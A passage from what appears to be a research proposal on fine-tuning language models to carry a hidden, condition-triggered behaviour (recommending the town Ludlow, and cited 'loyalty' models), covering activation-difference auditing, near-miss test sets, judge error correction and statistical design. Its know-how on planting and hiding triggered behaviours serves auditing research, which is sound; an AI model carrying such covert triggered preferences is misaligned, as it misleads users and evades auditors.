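Narrow fine-tuning also changes how a model processes text unrelated to the behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compares 33 model organisms with their original models on the first few words of random web pages. An auditing program using the differences in internal signals identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best program that could only chat with them.

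The paper attributes the effect to overfitting. All the training examples share a subject, so the model can lower its loss by always keeping that subject slightly active. In the toy model, this corresponds to a rise in the bias. When the researchers tested this explanation by removing the constant signal, the models did worse on their training text, and two of the three did better on random web text.

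For the Ludlow model, such a trace could mean that the town's name becomes a little more likely everywhere. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that had acquired a preference for a particular animal through fine-tuning. The training raised the probability of the animal's name at every position in a text, especially where the context resembled the training data. Szablewski and colleagues measured leakage directly in one-billion-parameter models with habits such as favouring Italian food. On prompts unrelated to the habit, the behaviour appeared in 0.14% of replies on average and never in more than 1%, compared with 0.02% for untrained models. A trace in the probabilities need not produce many visible false activations.

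Mixing in other data can weaken the traces. In the first of these studies, adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents reduced them considerably, and adding two for every document brought them close to the level of an untrained model. However, some models, especially a small Llama model, then learned the intended false facts less well.

Szablewski and colleagues got less consistent results when they kept the strength of the behaviour equal. Mixing in the same amount of unrelated data made the behaviour harder to read from internal signals in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about the same in four. Part of the earlier reduction may have come from weaker learning, but the studies also read the signals in different ways.

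This is another reason to include the unrelated-chat arm. Any 3,000 added conversations might weaken a constant preference for Ludlow, whether or not they contain information about the boundary. The near-misses might weaken it less than ordinary chat would, since most of them mention Ludlow and all of them concern places to go or live. A model trained on them could therefore misfire less in conversation but still carry a strong trace.

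The following checks would catch most of these problems:

| Check, compared with the untrained model | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Broad knowledge and instruction-following tests | General loss of ability |
| Advice on retirement without any mention of Ludlow | Damage close to the trained subject |
| Share of empty, repetitive or incoherent replies, for each kind of test conversation | Broken replies that pass for selectivity |
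| Length and formatting of ordinary replies | A style copied from the added data |
| Probability of "Ludlow" and of similar towns on random web text | A constant preference for the name |

The last check needs only the models' output probabilities. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses differences in these outputs to find the subject of narrow training, and it recovered words about baking from a model trained on false claims about cakes. The check should include similar towns, because a rise in probability for Ludlow alone would mean something different from a rise for every small English town.

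The researchers should set limits for the checks before they see any selectivity results, and report the runs that fail. Wang and colleagues could reasonably discard models with too many false activations because they were studying how easily auditors could find a bias. But in a study of selectivity, discarding those models would remove the differences that the experiment is meant to measure.

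## How to measure selectivity and analyse the results

A test of the Ludlow models should change one feature of the condition, and then two, to show at what point each model stops producing the hidden behaviour.

### A graded test set

| Step | Example of a user's message | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All features present | We loved Ludlow on holiday and we retire next year. Where should we live? | 400 |
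| One changed | We loved Hexham on holiday and we retire next year. Where should we live? | 400 of each of the three kinds |
| Two changed | We loved Hexham on holiday and I'm planning a school trip. Where should we go? | 100 of each of the three kinds |
| Ordinary chat | How long should I knead bread dough? | 4,000 |

The first two steps can use the same 400 stories, each in four versions. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) recommends also counting how often a model is right on every version of an example. Suppose a model's activation rate is 80% and its selectivity is 90% on each kind of near-miss. It could be right on all four versions of only 50% of the stories if its errors fall on different stories, or of up to 80% if they fall on the same ones. A figure near 80% would mean that a few odd stories cause most of the errors.

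The test should include some kinds of near-miss that no model saw in training. For example, a user might say they loved Ludlow in Vermont, ask for a retirement party venue, or want help proofreading someone else's letter about retiring to Ludlow. A model that handles the familiar kinds well but these badly has probably learned a list of exceptions.

A language model from another family should write half of the test conversations, and the results for each half should be reported separately. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the tested model is responding to the condition or to the writing style of its training data.

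Prepared conversations also fix the user's messages in advance, whereas in free-form conversations a person or another model plays the user and responds to each answer. The two methods can give very different results. Lamerton and Roger's three models with diluted training data activated in 55.5% to 64.5% of prepared conversations that met the condition, but in only 3 of 60 conversations in which an automated auditor played the principal's extreme supporters.

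Every result should be compared with that of the untrained model of the same size. In a free-form test, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of conversations, while the version trained to be loyal gave them in 40%. Without the untrained model's rate, the 40% would look like evidence of a loyalty.

Each step, and each kind of near-miss within it, should have its own score, because an average can hide large differences. The 78% selectivity of the positive-only loyalty model, for example, was an average of 95% and 61%.

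### Reading activation and selectivity together

The diluted loyalty models would probably look almost perfectly selective in free-form conversation, because they hardly activated at all. Plotting false activation against activation for each run's saved copies reveals this kind of failure.

The plot is easiest to read if both axes show log-odds, which are the logits of the toy model:

logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

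If a behaviour becomes weaker by the same amount everywhere, both logits fall equally and the point moves along a line with a slope of one. A model that discriminates better lies below that line. The vertical gap between the two logits gives a rough measure of discrimination:

*D* = logit(activation rate) − logit(false-activation rate)

For Lamerton and Roger's seven-billion-parameter models in the wrong situation, *D* is 2.5 after positive-only training and 5.0 after training with negatives.

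However, *D* does not replace comparison at the same activation rate, because it still depends on when training stops. In the toy model, *D* grows from 1.75 at an activation rate of 73% to 2.5 at 98%.

Measuring that rate needs a fairly large test. A model that activates in 80 of 100 conversations could have a true rate from 71% to 87%, which in the toy model corresponds to false-activation rates of 30% to 48%. It is better to fit a smooth curve through all of a run's saved copies and read off its value at 80% than to pick the copy that happened to score closest to 80%.

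Some curves will have several false-activation rates at almost the same activation rate. This happened with the sunset trigger, whose false activations declined only after activation had reached 100%. For such curves, the comparison should use the last false-activation rate and report the peak too.

### Log-probabilities for rates near 0% and 100%

Sampling replies gives little information about very rare behaviour. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that a sample of *n* replies will almost always contain no examples of a behaviour much rarer than one in *n*. A model that shows the behaviour in one reply in ten thousand and a model that shows it in one in a billion would both score zero on the Ludlow test.

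Testers can instead calculate how probable a model finds a particular reply, without waiting for it to appear. Let *y* be a reply such as "Choose Ludlow. Don't bother looking anywhere else." For a conversation *x*, the effect of training is

*m*(*x*) = log *p*(*y* | *x*, trained model) − log *p*(*y* | *x*, untrained model)

If training raises the reply's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, *m* is 6.9, although no sample of realistic size would contain the reply before or after training. Repeating the calculation with Tewkesbury in place of Ludlow shows whether the model has come to favour one town or has just become more one-sided. *m* is also useful near 100%, where sampled activation rates no longer distinguish a strong behaviour from a very strong one.

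Scores based on the probability of the correct answer can be much less noisy than ordinary benchmark scores. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), switching to them raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming tasks.

The weakness is that *y* is only one of thousands of ways a model can recommend Ludlow. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the probability of a specific output takes little compute to calculate but may not match how often the behaviour occurs. In the Ludlow experiment, the near-miss examples could also make all short, blunt replies less likely. Testers should therefore use several wordings that were not in the training data, and check that *m* tracks the sampled rate wherever both can be measured.

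Averaging log-probabilities can also hide the conversations that matter most. If 99 of 100 near-misses have a one-in-a-million chance of the behaviour and the other has a 50% chance, the real false-activation rate is 0.5%, but the average log-probability corresponds to about one in a million. For this reason, Jones and colleagues concentrate on the queries with the highest probabilities, and the Ludlow results should list those too.

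### Errors by the judge

A reply without the word "Ludlow" can't meet the definition, so a string search can rule out nearly all of the ordinary chat before any replies go to the judge. Near-misses still need a judge, and its verdicts need checking by hand because it can mistake balanced advice that mentions Ludlow for a one-sided recommendation.

Lamerton and Roger compared their judge's labels with their own on 50 conversations, and the labels agreed on 45. In all five disagreements, the judge labelled the conversation as showing loyalty and they did not. Their activation figures are therefore slight overestimates, as they write. But false alarms on near-misses make a model look less selective than it is, so they are wrong to say that their selectivity figures are slight overestimates too.

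The judge's errors were most common in conversations about the wrong politician, where only 7 of the 10 checked reports of loyalty were correct, a precision of 70%. At that precision, about 13 of the positive-only model's 19 reported false activations would be real. But because only 10 reports were checked, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%, which would make about 8 to 17 of the 19 real.

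The 90% agreement is not the judge's accuracy on a typical conversation, because Lamerton and Roger deliberately balanced the sample between conversations that the judge had and had not flagged. For a general correction, testers need two other numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the judge detects, and specificity is the share of the other cases that it correctly clears. The observed rate combines correct detections and false alarms:

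observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% reports false activations in 5% of the near-misses. The corrected rate is 0.02 / 0.87, or 2.3%. If the judge had reported 2%, the formula would give −1.1%, which testers would round up to zero. Even at 97% specificity, the judge wrongly reports false activations in 3% of the conversations that have none.

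*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty in the judge's accuracy. With 1,000 near-misses, and 200 hand-labelled replies that show the behaviour and 200 that don't, the 2.3% in the example has an interval of 0% to about 5%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the replies that don't show the behaviour, which are used to estimate specificity, and hardly any comes from those used to estimate sensitivity. Nearly all the hand-labelling for false-activation rates should therefore go to replies that don't show the behaviour. Sensitivity matters more for an activation rate of 80%.

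The correction assumes that the hand labels are right, that the judge does better than chance, and that its sensitivity and specificity are the same on the test replies as on the hand-labelled ones. The last assumption is the most likely to fail in this experiment, because models trained differently give different replies.

If 6 of the 19 false activations reported for Lamerton and Roger's positive-only model were the judge's mistakes, and it missed no real ones, its specificity on that model's replies was about 93%. At that specificity, the judge should have reported around 40 false alarms in the 600 wrong-politician conversations with their other six trained models, but it reported only one activation. The positive-only model's replies were evidently harder to classify, so it would be a mistake to correct every model's results with the same error rates.

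Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a similar problem when comparing six kinds of prompt. An automatic scorer did well overall (0.916 out of 1 on F1, a common accuracy measure), but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% between prompts. One apparent difference of 9.3 percentage points shrank to 2.3 when another language model relabelled the same replies. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using the same correction for two models can reverse which one looks better. A small denominator in the formula is a warning sign. When one judge marked biology answers, the denominator was 0.38 for one model but 0.09 for the other, where the judge was barely better than guessing.

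Each arm and model size needs its own hand-labelled replies, including some that the judge did not flag. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge found no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. No formula can recover the true rate when the judge reports zero defects. The labellers should not know which model wrote a reply.

Missing labels can also distort the measured activation rate. Lamerton and Roger's judge repeatedly refused to score at least one reply in 169 of 3,500 conversations, mostly where the activation condition held. They estimate that this could make the measured rate at most 3.5 percentage points too low. Choosing a harmless behaviour to study largely avoids such refusals.

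### How many conversations to test

The number of conversations depends on the size of the difference and on how close the rates are to 50%. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be two models' false-activation rates. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist, each model needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The table applies this to several pairs of selectivities.

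| Selectivities to distinguish | Conversations per model |
|---|---|
| 78% and 98.5% | 35 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 |
| 95% and 98% | 590 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,300 |
| 97.5% and 98% | 13,800 |

The top row shows the effect of negative examples on the loyalty models in the wrong-situation test, and the bottom row shows the gap between the largest and smallest models trained with those examples. Lamerton and Roger's 200 conversations were more than enough to detect the effect in the top row but far too few to detect the gap in the bottom row. The formula slightly underestimates the smallest sample sizes, and an exact test would need somewhat more than 35.

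Results also need intervals that work near zero. The simplest method adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, which is zero if no false activations occurred, so it would report absolute certainty. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the observed one. With *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

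If a model produces no false activations in 100 conversations, the upper limit on its false-activation rate is 3.7%, which is why a perfect score for the loyalty models had an interval of 96.3% to 100%. This result rules out a rate of 10% but not 2%, because a model with a 2% rate would produce no false activations in 13% of such tests. If there are still no false activations, the upper limit falls to just below 1% with 400 near-misses and just below 0.1% with 4,000 ordinary conversations.

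All these calculations treat the conversations as independent, but four versions of one story are not. For results that combine versions, the analysis should therefore resample whole stories to calculate confidence intervals.

### Trained models are the units

Thousands of conversations can show precisely how one trained model behaves, but not how another would behave after the same kind of training. Biologists use the term pseudoreplication for treating many measurements of one subject as if they came from many subjects. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives the example of one treated rat and one untreated rat, with 100 brain cells examined in each. The 200 measurements can't show whether the treatment had an effect, because any two rats differ. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, found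 pseudoreplication in 46% of a sample of published animal studies.

For claims about training, the independent unit is the fine-tuned model, and conversations with it are repeated measurements, like cells taken from one rat. The general rule for computing in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) is to count units at the level where the experimental conditions are independently redrawn. Here, each unit is a training run with a new random seed.

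Runs can differ a lot. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same data had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), two of three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model had accuracies near 76%, and the third had 68.7%. Three runs are too few to estimate this variation precisely. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7.

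Suppose that an arm's average false-activation rate is 22%, and that individual runs differ from it with a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance of the measured average is then

0.05² / runs + 0.22 × 0.78 / (runs × conversations per run)

| Runs | Conversations per run | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 3.3 points |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2.9 points |
| 6 | 200 | 2.4 points |

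Doubling the number of runs improves the estimate more than testing each model on ten times as many conversations. If runs vary this much, three seeds per arm should be enough to detect a 20-point effect of near-misses, but detecting a modest effect of model size would take more.

### Estimating the effects together

The results for the positives-only and near-miss arms can go into one statistical model. For near-miss conversation *i* and training run *j*, let

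logit(*p*ᵢⱼ) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*S* + *β*₂*N* + *β*₃*SN* + *u*ⱼ + *v*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability of a false activation. *S* is the number of doublings in size from seven billion parameters, so it is about −2.2 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.2 for the one with 32 billion. *N* is 1 if training included near-misses and 0 if it did not. The term *u*ⱼ lets some runs misfire more than others, and *v*ᵢ allows for harder conversations.

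| Coefficient | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *β*₀ | Log-odds of false activation at seven billion parameters with positives only | −1.27 |
| *β*₁ | Change in the log-odds for each doubling in size, with positives only | −0.2 |
| *β*₂ | Change from adding near-misses, at seven billion parameters | −2.92 |
| *β*₃ | Difference that near-misses make to the effect of each doubling | 0 |

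The values of *β*₀ and *β*₂ reproduce Lamerton and Roger's rates of 22% and 1.5%, and the other two are invented. The effect of each doubling when training includes near-misses is *β*₁ + *β*₃. If *β*₃ were 0.2, near-misses would cancel the benefit of size completely. With *β*₃ at zero, the predicted false-activation rates are:

| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives only | 30% | 22% | 15% |
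| With near-misses | 2.3% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

Size helps equally in both rows when measured in log-odds, but in percentage points it seems to matter far more without near-misses, where the rate falls by 15 points instead of 1.3. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, makes the general point that an interaction can appear on one scale and vanish on another. The experiment's report should give both scales, because percentage points show how many false activations users would encounter, while log-odds are better for judging whether size works the same way in both arms.

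The example also shows that a ceiling on selectivity can hide an effect of model size. Distinguishing the smallest model from the largest takes about 120 conversations per model in the top row and about 1,500 in the bottom row, before allowing for variation between runs.

*Once a Tree, Always a Tree? (2026)* is a close precedent for this analysis. It covers 72 separately trained language models and includes the same two kinds of variation, between runs and between test items. It estimates a separate average for each combination of conditions rather than assuming a straight line. The Ludlow analysis should include this approach too, because an effect of size may appear only in the smallest model.

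If none of the near-miss models of a given size misfires, the data put no lower limit on their log-odds, and standard fitting methods fail. The same problem arose in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), where 82% of the combinations of task and condition were either all correct or all wrong. Mild prior assumptions about plausible values, which *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* also used, keep the estimates finite. But the estimate of *β*₃ may then come mostly from those assumptions, so the analysts should vary them and check whether the answer changes. A second analysis, of the log-probability scores, avoids the problem of zero misfires.

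The researchers should choose the main comparison in advance, because with four model sizes, several arms and many kinds of near-miss, some comparisons could easily show an effect by chance. A sensible choice is the effect of model size when training uses only positive examples, measured on near-misses with one feature changed, at an activation rate of 80%. Fitting the same statistical model to the positive conversations at the end of training would show whether training on near-misses or model size also changes the activation rate.

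### What the possible results would mean

The rates in this table are false-activation rates on near-misses at equal activation, unless it says otherwise.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| With positives only, the rate falls as models grow. With near-misses, it is close to zero at every size. | Larger models keep the behaviour closer to its condition when nobody shows them the boundary. The near-miss results are at a ceiling and could hide a further effect of size. |
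| With positives only, the rate rises as models grow. With near-misses, it is close to zero at every size. | Larger models generalise more broadly from positive examples, so they benefit more from near-misses. |
| With positives only, the rate is high and similar at every size. Near-misses lower it everywhere. | Negative examples matter, and size matters little within the tested range, provided the intervals are narrow enough to exclude a useful effect. |
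| The odds fall with size by the same factor in both arms. | Size and near-misses help separately. The benefit of size will look much smaller in percentage points when training includes near-misses. |
| The rate is close to zero in both arms at every size. | The test is too easy to show an effect of either factor. Harder near-misses or log-probabilities might reveal one. |
| Near-misses lower false activation and activation together in the smallest model, with no gain at equal activation. | The smallest model probably can't tell the cases apart. |
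| Plain advice on other subjects works as well as near-misses. | The improvement comes from a general habit of balanced advice, and examples near the boundary add nothing. |
| The rate is low on near-misses of the trained kinds but high on new kinds. | The model has learned particular exceptions instead of the whole condition. |
| Untrained models show the behaviour about as often as trained ones. | The original model accounts for the apparent false activations, and the behaviour needs a stricter definition. |
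| Runs within an arm differ as much as the arms do. | The experiment can't separate the effect of training from chance, and more conversations would not help. It needs more runs. |
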